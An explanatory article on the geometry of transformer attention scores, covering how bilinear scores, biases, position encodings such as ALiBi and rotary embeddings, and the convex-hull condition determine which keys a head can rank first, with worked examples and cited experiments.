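# Which orderings a single bilinear attention score can express

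## How an attention head scores and orders its keys

A transformer is the neural network behind today's large language models. It cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, digits) and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that each layer updates in turn. Most operations in a layer work on one token at a time, but attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For the current token, a head gives every earlier token a numerical score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns a weighted average of vectors computed from those earlier tokens.

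An attention head orders the earlier tokens by score, and the highest-scoring token gets the largest weight. What the head can select, look up or compare therefore depends on which orders it can produce. The score is the product of two vectors with a fixed matrix between them, which is simple enough that one can often work out exactly which orders are possible. For example, a head can easily favour the largest number in a list, but favouring the smallest number above 3 is harder, and whether a head can do it depends on how the network represents numbers as vectors.

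### The score and its rank

Call the vector of the current token the query, q, and the vector of a token that the head can draw on a key, k. Training gives each head a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K. Both shrink a token's vector of d entries to a much shorter one of n entries, where n is the head dimension. The score is the dot product of the two short vectors:

score(q, k) = (W_Q q)·(W_K k) = q·Wk, with W = W_QᵀW_K.

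Many papers use "query" and "key" to mean the short vectors W_Q q and W_K k. The merged form is more convenient here because the scores depend on the two matrices only through their product. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) uses the merged form to analyse small transformers, but notes that running a model this way would be very inefficient. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in q for a fixed k and in k for a fixed q. For a fixed query, doubling a key doubles its score, and the score of the sum of two keys is the sum of their scores.

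W is a d × d matrix, but the head maps each query and key to n numbers before comparing them, so the rank r of W is at most n. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) states this bound for each head separately. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the head can tell keys apart. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 as common head dimensions. The main model in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024), which was trained to do addition, has token vectors with 512 entries and heads of dimension 64. Each of its heads therefore has at least 448 independent directions in which two keys can differ and still get the same score for every possible query.

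### From scores to weights

A language model must not draw on tokens that come later in the text, so a causal mask replaces their scores with minus infinity. A strict mask removes the current token as well. Softmax then turns the remaining scores into weights:

weight(k) = e^score(k) / (sum of e^score over all keys).

The exponential function is increasing and all keys share the same divisor, so the weights have the same order as the scores. Models usually divide the scores by √n beforehand, which changes the gaps between them but not their order.

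The ratio of two keys' weights is e raised to the difference of their scores. The weights therefore depend only on differences between scores, and a term that depends only on the query drops out because it is the same for every key. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) gives an example in which scores of 0.1 and 0.2 produce the same weights as scores of 5.1 and 5.2.

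Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, an idealisation in which a head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring key. Variants differ in how they treat ties. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) define versions that choose the leftmost tied key, choose the rightmost, or average over all of them. They also warn that earlier authors used "hard attention" for different versions, so readers need to check which one a theorem covers. Hard attention lets theorists study which key scores highest without considering the margin. A softmax head always gives some weight to lower-scoring keys, and how large the margin must be to make their effect harmless is a separate problem.

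### Five keys and four tasks

Suppose the context holds five number tokens with the values 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, and that they arrived in the order 5, 2, 9, 3, 6. The current token comes after them, has the value 3, and lies outside its own candidates because of a strict mask. Four things one might want from the head are:

| Task | Key that must come first | Natural order of all five |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 9 | 9, 6, 5, 3, 2 |
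| Most recent | 6 | 6, 3, 9, 2, 5 |
| Nearest in value to the query | 3 | 3, 2, 5, 6, 9 |
| Successor: smallest key strictly above the query | 5 | none, only the top place counts |

The current token's value doesn't affect which key is largest or most recent. But if that value changes from 3 to 5, the nearest key becomes 5 and the successor becomes 6, so finding these keys requires a score whose ordering of the keys depends on the query.

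The table also mixes selection with ordering, which is a stricter requirement. Selection requires only that one particular key come first, which is all that hard attention uses, while an ordering specifies the position of every key. For example, a head could rank 3 first and then 9 ahead of 2, which would select the nearest key correctly but get the ordering by distance wrong.

### A preference that ignores the query

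"Largest" calls for a score that depends on the key and ignores the query, and at first sight q·Wk has no room for one, since each term in it multiplies an entry of q by an entry of k. Bias vectors supply the room. Many heads add a learned constant vector to each of the short vectors, and the product then expands into four terms:

(W_Q q + b_Q)·(W_K k + b_K) = q·Wk + b_Q·W_K k + W_Q q·b_K + b_Q·b_K.

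The last two terms are the same for every key, so softmax cancels them and the key bias b_K has no effect on the attention weights. The remaining bias term, b_Q·W_K k, varies from key to key, so it favors some keys over others regardless of the query.

Namazifar and colleagues tested this on classifiers built from the language model RoBERTa-large by replacing the biases with random numbers between −5 and 5. On SST-2, which tests whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone, accuracy stayed at 0.9644 when they randomized the key biases and fell to 0.7007 when they randomized the query biases. The drop shows that query biases matter, but it is less informative than the unchanged accuracy because random values that large would do damage however little the trained model relied on the originals. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) reaches the same conclusion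 about key biases by algebra alone.

A score with biases is one example of a score that is linear plus a constant in the query and in the key separately. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, proves that every such score splits in exactly one way into a bilinear part, a part linear in the key, a part linear in the query, and a constant. Softmax cancels the query part and the constant, so only q·Wk + u·k, for some fixed vector u, can affect the order of the keys.

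Even this can go back into a purely bilinear form. Append a coordinate that always equals 1 to the query, and add u to W as an extra row. The new score is then

(q, 1)·(Wk, u·k) = q·Wk + u·k.

Elhage and colleagues leave biases out of their analysis because a model with "a dimension that is always one" can imitate them. Only the 1 in the query affects the order of the keys. A 1 in the key multiplies a term that depends only on the query, so it adds the same amount to every key's score. The extra row can raise the rank of the score matrix by one, but a head of dimension n limits that rank to n.

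"Linear in the key" means linear in the key's vector, which may itself be a nonlinear function of the token's value or position. One lookup construction in Yang and colleagues' collection has the query (q, 1) and the key (2j, −j²), where q is now a plain number and j is the key's position. The score is 2qj − j², and the query's constant 1 multiplies the key's second entry to give the term −j².

Trained models seem to favor some keys regardless of the query. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) broke the scores of attention heads in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku into contributions from interpretable features. In some heads, the query-side bias interacted with features for names, which the researchers interpreted as a tendency to attend to name tokens whatever the query.

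Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, report something similar in image models. A few keys take a large share of the weight from nearly all queries, and more so in deeper layers. When they gave every head an extra score for each key, shared by all queries, fine-tuning brought that score close to the key's average query-key score. The maps in the body of the paper come mostly from one image and one head at three depths, so they show that the pattern exists but are weaker evidence of how common it is.

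### One query, one direction

Now hold the query fixed. Wᵀq is then a fixed vector, w, and the score of each key is w·k. Geometrically, the head drops every key perpendicularly onto the line through w and reads off the order in which they land. Key a comes ahead of key b exactly when

q·W(a − b) > 0,

that is, when the step from b to a points at least partly along w. The length of w affects the margins and has no effect on the order.

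Let each of the five keys have two coordinates, its value and its place in the order of arrival: (5, 1), (2, 2), (9, 3), (3, 4), (6, 5). Let W be the identity matrix, so that w equals q. A query pointing along (1, 0) scores the keys by value. Listed by value from highest score to lowest, the keys are then 9, 6, 5, 3, 2. A query pointing along (0, 1) scores them by recency and gives 6, 3, 9, 2, 5. A query pointing along (1, 1) scores them by the sum of the two coordinates and gives 9, 6, 3, 5, 2.

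As the query turns from the first axis to the second, two keys swap places in the order whenever w becomes perpendicular to the difference between them. Keys 5 and 3 swap at (3, 2), where both score 17, and keys 9 and 6 swap at (2, 3), where both score 27.

The rank of W limits the directions w can take. If W has rank r, every query gives a w in the same r-dimensional space, however many entries the token vectors have. If W has rank one, that space is a line, so the head can only put the keys in one order or its reverse, or tie them all when w is zero.

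The sign test also involves only the two keys being compared. Adding a third key therefore changes every key's weight but never reverses the order of two keys whose vectors stay the same. The vectors can change in deeper layers, where each token's vector already reflects the tokens before it.

Most current transformers rescale each token's vector to a standard length before the head uses it. Rescaling the query multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, so their order doesn't change. Rescaling the keys can change the order, because each key is divided by its own number. Suppose the token with value 9 has a vector of length 18 and the token with value 6 has one of length 10. After rescaling to length 1, their value coordinates are 0.5 and 0.6. A head meant to rank the largest value first would then rank 6 above 9, because of the other components in the first token's vector.

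Menary and colleagues study this interference by randomly perturbing the vector lengths in their addition model. At a noise level of 11%, a different key received the most weight in 1% of the cases where one key had held at least 95% of the weight. The effect is therefore modest, at least in that model. The geometry is exact if k stands for the vector after rescaling.

The other complication is rotary position embedding, a common method of encoding token positions that rotates the short query and key vectors by angles that depend on their positions. As Kamath and colleagues point out, position then affects the score without being present in the token vectors. In O'Desky's formula, the rotation depends on the distance between the two tokens, which is equivalent to rotating each short vector according to its own position. For a given query, the head still projects points onto one direction,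 but the points are now the rotated keys. Position has become part of the key encoding, the map from a token's value or position to its key vector.

### What "a head cannot do this" might mean

A claim that attention can or cannot produce some ordering may be about a particular head, the best possible head, or a whole network. People easily confuse these three cases, but whether the ordering is possible depends on which one is meant.

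For a given head, W and the key encoding are fixed and only the query varies. Suppose each key is encoded as one coordinate, the number itself. Then w is also a single number. The keys are ordered 9, 6, 5, 3, 2 if w is positive and 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 if it is negative. This head can produce only these two of the 120 possible orders. The key 5 comes first in neither, so no query can make this head select the successor of 3.

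A designer who can also choose the encoding can produce many more orders. If each value has its own axis, so that 5 becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), then w is a list of five scores, one for each value, and a head of rank five can produce all 120 orders. The drawback is that the vectors get long. Yang and colleagues describe a lookup that encodes positions this way, and its vectors must grow in proportion to the longest sequence it has to handle. An impossibility result therefore has to specify which encodings it covers. Real models fall between a fixed encoding and a freely chosen one, because they can learn a separate vector for each token, but training determines those vectors and the model also uses the same coordinates for many other purposes.

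A network can still answer correctly when one of its heads ranks a wrong key first, because later layers receive a blend of many keys and the results of other heads. Kamath and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating a name from earlier in a prompt. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the heads. They guess that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head compensates. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many interventions sufficed.

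A head may also rank exactly the right key first and contribute nothing useful, because the matrices that determine what it copies are separate from those that determine where it copies from, as Elhage and colleagues stress.

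## Largest, smallest and most recent: orderings along one fixed direction

The simplest head that ranks anything at all has a score matrix of rank one. Such a matrix is a column vector times a row vector, W = ghᵀ, so the score is a product of two ordinary numbers:

score(q, k) = (g·q)(h·k) = a(q)·b(k).

The term a(q) depends only on the query and b(k) only on the key, so the head reduces each key to one number, b(k). That number is enough to express "largest", "smallest" and "most recent", but not "nearest" or "successor".

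### One order and its reverse

Compare any two keys, k and k′. Their scores differ by

a(q)·(b(k) − b(k′)).

If a(q) is positive, the keys are ranked in descending order of b. If a(q) is negative, every difference changes sign and the order is reversed. If a(q) is zero, all the keys tie. These are the only cases for any query and any number of keys.

A key in the middle therefore never comes first. Suppose b(k₁) < b(k₂) < b(k₃). Then k₂ scores below k₃ when a(q) is positive, below k₁ when a(q) is negative, and the same as both when a(q) is zero. In the running example, where b equals the value, only 9 and 2 can come first.

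"Middle" means the middle of b, which needn't be the middle of the values. An encoding that gives the token 5 the largest b puts 5 first for every query with positive a(q). A designer who controls the encoding can choose any order of the keys, but the head can then produce only that order and its reverse. No encoding makes the successor task possible, because the successors of 2, 3 and 5 are 3, 5 and 6, which are three different winners, and a rank-one head has at most two.

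The theorem applies to the score once the matrix includes the query bias, which adds the term u·k. If u·k is a multiple of b(k), it only shifts a(q) by a constant. Otherwise, the combined matrix has rank two even though W has rank one, and the argument above fails. For example, in the position lookup 2qj − j², the term 2qj alone has rank one and can only favour one end of the sequence, but adding −j² lets the query put any position first.

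### What the query still controls

The query sets the sign and size of a(q) but not the order. The table gives the softmax weights of the five keys when b is the value.

| a(q) | 9 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.933 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.289 | 0.214 | 0.194 | 0.159 | 0.144 |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| −1 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 0.256 | 0.696 |

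A larger a(q) puts more weight on 9, and a negative a(q) makes the head attend most to the minimum. The minimum gets less weight at a(q) = −1 than the maximum gets at a(q) = 1 because 2 is only one unit below the next value, 3, while 9 is three units above 6.

At zero, the head scores all keys equally and averages their values. The average of these five values is 5, so the head would return 5 even though the key 5 scores no higher than the others. If the 9 were a 14, the head would return 6. A rank-one head can therefore output a middle value by averaging, but it can't use this to pick out a particular middle key.

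Averaging is useful in its own right. In one of the constructions that Yang and colleagues collect, a marker at the start of the text has the value 1 and every other token has the value 0. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the first i tokens therefore returns 1/i, which later layers can use as a position code.

### Models trained to find the largest number

Trained networks learn rank-one scores when these suit the task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer and one head, with no bias vectors and a learned vector for every number and every position. Their average accuracy over all possible lists was 0.9992.

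The head dimension was 32, so the score matrix could have had a rank as high as 32. The researchers tabulated the score for each pair of the 64 possible query numbers and 64 possible key numbers, averaging out the effect of key position. They then used singular value decomposition to split the table into rank-one pieces, each with a singular value that measures its size. The largest singular value was about 7,800, roughly 620 times the next, which was about 13.

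That dominant piece has the form a(q)·b(k). Its query side is nearly constant, with entries of about 0.1243, while a perfectly constant unit vector with 64 entries would have 0.125 in each. Its key side rises steadily with the number. The constant could come from the position vector, which is the same for every query because the query is always the last token of the list. The models have no biases that could supply it.

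After the usual division by √n, the score rises by 1.236 on average when the key's number goes up by one. Each number therefore gets about e^1.236 ≈ 3.44 times the weight of the number just below it. There are at most 31 leftover pieces, and if all were as large as the second, they would change a typical score by only about 0.2.

With a ratio of 3.44, the largest number in the list 63, 62, 62, 62 gets only 3.44/6.44, or 53%, of the weight, and the three copies of 62 share the rest. The slope is only slightly above ln 3 ≈ 1.10, at which the three copies together would get as much weight as 63. More copies of 62 in a longer list would reduce the share of 63 further. The ratio grows exponentially with the gap between the numbers, so 60 gets over 200,000 times the weight of 50.

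The rest of the model mostly copies whatever the head attends to. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which affects roughly 0.01% of lists. Position has almost no influence on the scores, and when the researchers removed its contribution, accuracy was 0.9993.

Gross and colleagues also used this description to formally prove lower bounds on the model's accuracy. One proof uses the full score table and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.702. A similar proof uses a low-rank version of the table, assumes the worst case for the remainder, and guarantees at least 0.675. Using the low-rank version therefore lowers the guarantee only slightly. Both guarantees are far below the measured accuracy because worst-case errors add up across the model.

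This is strong evidence for one small architecture on one task. The task is about as favourable as possible, because the right ordering never depends on the query. Finding the smallest number would need only a change of sign, and a 2026 experiment, discussed later, trained models to do that.

### Most recent is largest position

The same head selects the most recent token when position replaces the value. The key must have a coordinate p(j) that increases with position j, and a(q) must be positive.

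The score is highest at the last position in the whole text, so it ranks the most recent token first only when a causal mask hides later positions. With an ordinary causal mask, the top-ranked token is the current one, while with a strict mask it is the previous one. Yang and colleagues use the code j/n for the strict case, where n is the length of the text.

Without a mask, every token ranks the last token highest, which can also be useful. *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) numbers positions from zero and gives position j the code 1/(j + 1), which decreases along the text. The query side reverses the sign, so the score is −1/((i + 1)(j + 1)) for a query at position i. This score is highest at the last position, so every query can read off the length of the text.

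Under hard attention any increasing code will do. Under softmax the choice matters, as the figures for 1,000 positions and a(q) = 1 show.

| Code for position j | First to last | Gap between last two | Weight on the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| j | 999 | 1 | 0.632 |
| j/1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0016 |
| −1/j | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |

Equal weights would be 0.001 each, so the two bounded codes order the keys correctly but barely concentrate weight on the highest-scoring one. Multiplying a(q) by 1,000 makes attention with j/1,000 as sharp as with j. The code −1/j would need a factor of about a million, because nearly all of its range is covered by the first few positions.

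Some models learn a separate vector for each position instead of using a formula. Training then determines p(j), but only for positions within the longest text it covered. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the head had to attend a fixed number of tokens back. With absolute position vectors, accuracy was 1.00 at the trained lengths and about 0.07 beyond them, where guessing would give 0.05.

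### A fixed penalty for distance

Another approach adds recency directly to the score. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, introduced Attention with Linear Biases, or ALiBi, which drops position vectors and subtracts a penalty proportional to distance:

score = q·k − m(i − j).

Here q and k are the head's short query and key vectors, i and j are their positions, and m is a slope fixed before training. The penalty equals mj − mi. The term −mi is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves only mj. ALiBi therefore orders keys exactly as if each key had an extra coordinate equal to its position j and every query had the value m in that coordinate. If the content scores q·k are all equal, the head ranks keys by recency at any text length.

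In a model with eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. At a slope of 1/2, each token gets 1.65 times the weight of an otherwise equal token one position further back, and at 1/256 it gets 1.004 times as much. To make up for being 20 positions further back, a key's content score must be 10 points higher in the steepest head but only 0.08 points higher in the gentlest.

Unlike the effect of a learned position coordinate, the penalty doesn't depend on the query. No query can reverse it or switch it off, though larger content scores can outweigh it. Press and colleagues tried learning the slopes, but the resulting models performed worse on long texts. With fixed slopes, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 1,024-token sequences predicted 2,048-token sequences as well as a model with an older position encoding trained on 2,048-token sequences. This is evidence that a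 recency preference carries over to longer texts, but overall prediction quality doesn't show which token any one head ranks first.

ALiBi is a special case of a design that *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) writes as q·k + b(i − j), where b can be any function of the distance. The language model T5 learns a separate value of b for each short distance and shares values among longer ones. This learned b need not decrease with distance, and it cannot distinguish two distant keys that share a value.

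### Why rotary recency has a limited range

Rotary embeddings behave differently. They split the short query and key vectors into pairs of coordinates. Each pair is an arrow in a plane, and the model turns it by an angle of θ for every position in the text. If the two arrows start out an angle φ apart and their lengths multiply to A, their dot product at distance d is A cos(dθ + φ). Adding up all the pairs gives

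score(d) = A₁ cos(dθ₁ + φ₁) + A₂ cos(dθ₂ + φ₂) + …

The contents of the two tokens set the A's and φ's, and the model's design fixes the θ's. *Beyond Real* (2025) gives a common choice as the default, with θ ranging from 1 for the fastest pair to about 1/10,000 for the slowest.

If keys are identical except for their distance d, a single pair with θ = 1, φ = 0 and A = 1 gives scores of 0.54, −0.42, −0.99, −0.65, 0.28 and 0.96 at distances 1 to 6. The key six places back therefore outranks the key one place back. With a slower pair, where θ = 0.001 and φ is a quarter turn, the score is −sin(d/1,000). This falls steadily until d reaches about 1,570, so nearer keys score higher up to that distance. Over the first 1,000 positions the score is close to a straight line, so the head acts much like ALiBi.

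A single cosine can fall for at most π/θ positions before it turns, and one step changes it by at most Aθ. Halving θ therefore doubles the range but halves the largest possible gap between the scores of neighbouring positions. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) reports that, with the settings of the language model Llama 3, the fastest pair makes more than 5,215 full turns over 32,768 tokens and the slowest about a hundredth of one. The slowest pair could rank keys by recency over more than a million tokens, but moving a key by one position would change its score by at most about two millionths of A.

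Even a sum of several rotating pairs can't keep falling at all distances, or guarantee the nearer of two identical keys a fixed minimum lead. With finitely many pairs, some long distance D brings all the arrows almost back to where they started, so the score at distance 1 + D is almost the same as at distance 1. But a score that always fell would be lower at 1 + D than at 2, and so lower than at 1 by more than the drop from 1 to 2.

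Rotary embeddings tend to favour nearby tokens on average, but for a particular query and pair of keys, either the nearer or the farther token may score higher. *Beyond Real* derives a decline with distance when averaging over random queries and keys. *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) finds that this average bias works against distant tokens up to a certain scale and oscillates at very long distances. *LLM Biases* (2026) shows that which of two identical keys scores higher depends on the amplitudes and phases as well as on the distances.

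Rotary scores have a clear advantage over a learned table of positions because they depend only on distance. A head that scores the token one place back highest will still do so in longer texts, unless one of the newly available distances scores higher. In the experiment with absolute position vectors described above, rotary models still selected the right distance as the texts grew from 12 to 48 tokens, but the peak of their attention became lower and their accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.83.

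In rotary recency, each pair contributes two coordinates, and the direction along which the head scores the keys turns as the query moves through the text. Within a limited range, the head still orders the keys as it would along one fixed direction.

The rotation also affects scores for content, since it acts on the whole query and key. Changing position alone can reverse which of two different tokens a query prefers, which Wu and colleagues call semantic reversal. Slowing or weakening the fast pairs makes reversals rarer but neighbouring positions harder to tell apart. Wu and colleagues derive, under fairly specific conditions, a context length beyond which a given comparison can't avoid both problems. Rescaling the fast pairs without retraining raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These maximum gains show that the balance matters in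 real models, but not how much it typically matters.

### The most recent key that matches

Often a model needs the latest token of a certain kind, such as the last value assigned to a variable. A score can do this by adding a position term to a match term:

score = M·match(q, k) + s·j,

where match is 1 if the key fits the query and 0 otherwise. If M is large enough, every matching key comes ahead of every non-matching one, and position only settles the order within each group. This is a lexicographic order, the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only when the first letters are equal. The position term has rank one, but the match term usually needs more directions, one for each symbol in the simplest encoding.

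The match term must exceed the whole range of the position term. In a text of n tokens the worst case is a match at position 1 against a non-match at position n, so the condition is M > s(n − 1). For 1,000 positions:

| M | s | Match at position 1 | Non-match at position 1,000 | Lead of a match over a match one place earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 500 | 1 | 501 | 1,000 | 1 |
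| 1 | 0.001 | 1.001 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

With M = 500, the order breaks when a non-matching key comes more than 500 positions after the last match, because it then scores higher than every match. For example, a match at position 300 scores 800, but a non-match at position 900 scores 900.

In the last row, the order is correct and the match term is much larger than it needs to be, but the position term is too small for softmax to concentrate the weight on the newest match. If ten matching keys are adjacent, the newest gets about 10% of the weight, compared with 63% when s is 1. To guarantee a margin of 1 in both comparisons, M must be 1,000 and s must be 1, which spreads the scores over 1,999 units. Doubling the number of positions about doubles the required spread.

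Yang and colleagues use the same idea to break ties by position. When the best matches outscore all weaker ones by more than γ, adding γ·j/n to the score at position j selects the latest of the best matches, because the added term varies by less than γ. Subtracting the term selects the earliest. One of their examples continues the string ACABDACDCA by finding the last A that had a successor and copying the letter after it. An earlier layer gives each position the letter before it, so positions 2, 4 and 7 match. With M = 1 and a position term of j/10, they score 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7, while the best non-match, position 10, scores 1.0. The head picks position 7 and copies a C. If the position term were four times as large, position 7 would score 3.8 and position 10 would score 4.0, so the head would copy the wrong letter.

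Barceló and colleagues leave a far wider safety margin in a construction that finds the first position, from the current one onward, where some condition fails. Positions where the condition holds lose 10 points, while the position term, a cosine, varies by less than 0.05. But the cosine's steps shrink so quickly that by position 30 two neighbouring candidates can differ by about 10⁻²⁰, too little for ordinary computer arithmetic to register next to a score near 1.

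Language models make the kind of errors one would expect from a strong match term and a weak position term. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave Qwen2.5-7B texts that repeatedly assign new values to the same variable, then asked for the current value. In 331 of 333 wrong answers, the model returned an old value of the right variable. In a related set of dialogues, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points larger for wrong answers than for correct ones, after adjusting for length.

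But the match term doesn't always determine the answer. In some of the dialogues, the current value was far from the question and an update to a different variable was close to it. In these cases, old values of the right variable accounted for 16.0% of answers and values of the wrong variable for 16.5%. These answers come from a whole network with many heads, so they can't show that any single head uses a score of the form above. The evidence for a link to attention is stronger in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Removing the heads that promoted old values corrected 38.4% of such errors, compared with 8.7% for removing randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

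Even a head that always selected the most recent match would fail on some of these dialogues. When someone mentioned an old preference again near the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value 75.5 to 94.5% of the time. The repeated mention matches the variable and comes later than the true update, so a lexicographic score ranks it first. Labelling the mention as historical lowered the rate to 25.5%. To get these cases right, the match term has to distinguish an update from a mention. A better position term wouldn't help.

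## Which keys can ever be ranked first

A rank-one head can rank only the keys at the two ends of its line first. A head of higher rank can rank more keys first, but some keys may still never rank first under any query, depending on where they lie among the other keys.

### The convex hull condition

If W has rank r, the score can be written as (Aq)·(Bk), where A and B each turn a token vector into r numbers. We call Bk the projected key and write w for Aq, the query's direction in the head's r dimensions. A suitable query can make w any list of r numbers, so the problem is to find which projected keys, as points in r dimensions, can score highest for some w.

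The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. In a plane, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins, and its corners are its vertices. The condition is:

A key can rank strictly first for some query if and only if its projection is a vertex of the convex hull of all the projected keys and no other key has the same projection.

*The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) illustrates the simplest case of a point that cannot be ranked first, a point inside a triangle of three others. For example, the corners could be at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6), and the inner point at (2, 2). For w = (a, b), the corners score 0, 6a and 6b, and the inner point scores their average, 2a + 2b. An average is never above the largest of its numbers or below the smallest, so the inner point can never be strictly first or strictly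 last.

The same argument proves one half of the condition. Any point that is not a vertex is a weighted average of other points in the set. Since the score is linear in the projected key, that point's score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it can't exceed all of them.

For the other half, let p be a vertex that no other key shares, so p lies outside the hull of the remaining keys. Let c be the point of that smaller hull closest to p, and let w = p − c. No point x in the smaller hull can have w·x greater than w·c, because a short step from c towards x would then lead closer to p. Every other key therefore scores at most w·c, while p scores w·c + |w|². So p ranks first by at least |w|², the squared distance from p to the smaller hull.

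*Exact Fusion of Softmax Attention Heads Can Require Exponentially Many Atoms* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly stronger version, in which each vertex scores highest for every direction in an open cone. A small enough change to a query whose direction lies in that cone therefore leaves the same key first.

When the keys lie on a line, their hull is a segment and only its two ends are vertices, which is the rank-one result. In a plane, every key can be a vertex. Cover's companion picture has four points at the corners of a quadrilateral, and each can come first. Both of his pictures allow 12 of the 24 possible orders, so the number of orders doesn't determine which points can come first.

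Softmax doesn't help an inner key rank first. The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so the key at the centre of the triangle gets at most a third of the corners' combined weight, which is at most a quarter of the total.

### The five keys again

With value and place of arrival as coordinates, the running example has the keys (5, 1), (2, 2), (9, 3), (3, 4) and (6, 5). All five are vertices, and each comes first for some direction:

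| Direction w | First key | Its score | Next key | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| (−1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | −2 | 3 | −3 |
| (0, −1) | 5 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

The last query selects key 5 because it arrived earliest, not because it is the successor of 3. If a key is a vertex, some query selects it, but that needn't be the query the task supplies.

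Now swap the arrival times of 5 and 9, so that 5 moves to (5, 3) and 9 moves to (9, 1). The key 5 is then inside the hull, because

(5, 3) = 0.2·(9, 1) + 0.4·(2, 2) + 0.4·(6, 5).

Whether any query can rank a key first depends on the other keys in the context. If those keys change, a key that could be ranked first may no longer be, even though the key itself and the head are unchanged.

A query bias changes the condition slightly. It adds a coordinate in which every query has a 1, so no query can point downwards along that coordinate, and only vertices on the upper side of the hull can rank first. In the position lookup described earlier, the keys (2j, −j²) lie on an arch, so they are all on the upper side of the hull. With j² instead of −j², the curve would be bowl-shaped and only the first and last positions could rank first.

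### Words that no context can predict

Researchers first studied this problem in the output layers of language models, which choose the next word. An output layer computes the dot product of a context vector with a learned vector for each word in the vocabulary, then applies softmax. The context vector acts as the query and the word vectors as the keys.

*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved that if a word's vector lies inside the hull, some word on the hull is always more probable. Rare words often have short vectors, which are more likely to lie inside the hull. In the paper's example, if the vector for "America" were inside the hull, the model could never rank "America" first, even after "the United States of".

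They looked for the effect in small recurrent language models, whose word vectors had 50 to 200 entries. In one model, the 500 interior words that reached the highest probabilities had an average peak of 0.004% with 50 entries and 0.113% with 200. For words not classed as interior, the figures were 44.3% and 99.0%. Finding the exact hull was too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate test, tuned to class at least 1,000 words as interior. The number it found is therefore poor evidence of how common interior words are.

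Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test that also handles biases. For a word t with vector v_t and bias b_t, a linear-programming solver looks for a context vector x that satisfies

v_t·x + b_t > v_i·x + b_i for every other word i.

A word is "unargmaxable" if no x gives it the highest score. The solver that checks whether such an x exists is slow, so a quicker search runs first. The search starts at x = v_t, the word's own vector, and whenever another word scores highest, it reflects x across the plane where the two words' scores are equal. The solver checks only the words that still haven't scored highest after 2,500 steps.

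The researchers found no unargmaxable words in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2. They found some in 13 of 143 translation models, but these were mostly rare fragments of text that would hardly affect a translation. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applies their code to two more transformer language models and finds none.

High dimension explains much of this. Grivas and colleagues also tested random vectors with entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and with 10,000 of them they expected no unargmaxable ones beyond 30 dimensions. By a rough calculation, a typical vector in 30 dimensions has a dot product of about 10 with itself and at most about 7 with any of the others, so a query equal to the vector ranks it first. In 8 dimensions, those values are about 2.7 and a little over 3, so the same query usually ranks another vector first.

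### Unselectable keys in attention

In attention, the points are the keys in the current context, so the hull changes with every text. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, applied the hull argument to these keys and called those that can't come first "unselectable". They argued that layer normalisation (LayerNorm), a standard rescaling step before attention, prevents keys from being unselectable.

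LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. Leaving aside learned adjustments, every vector of d entries then has length √d. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, give a formula that shows why equal lengths help. For a projected key p,

2w·p = |w|² − (|w − p|² − |p|²).

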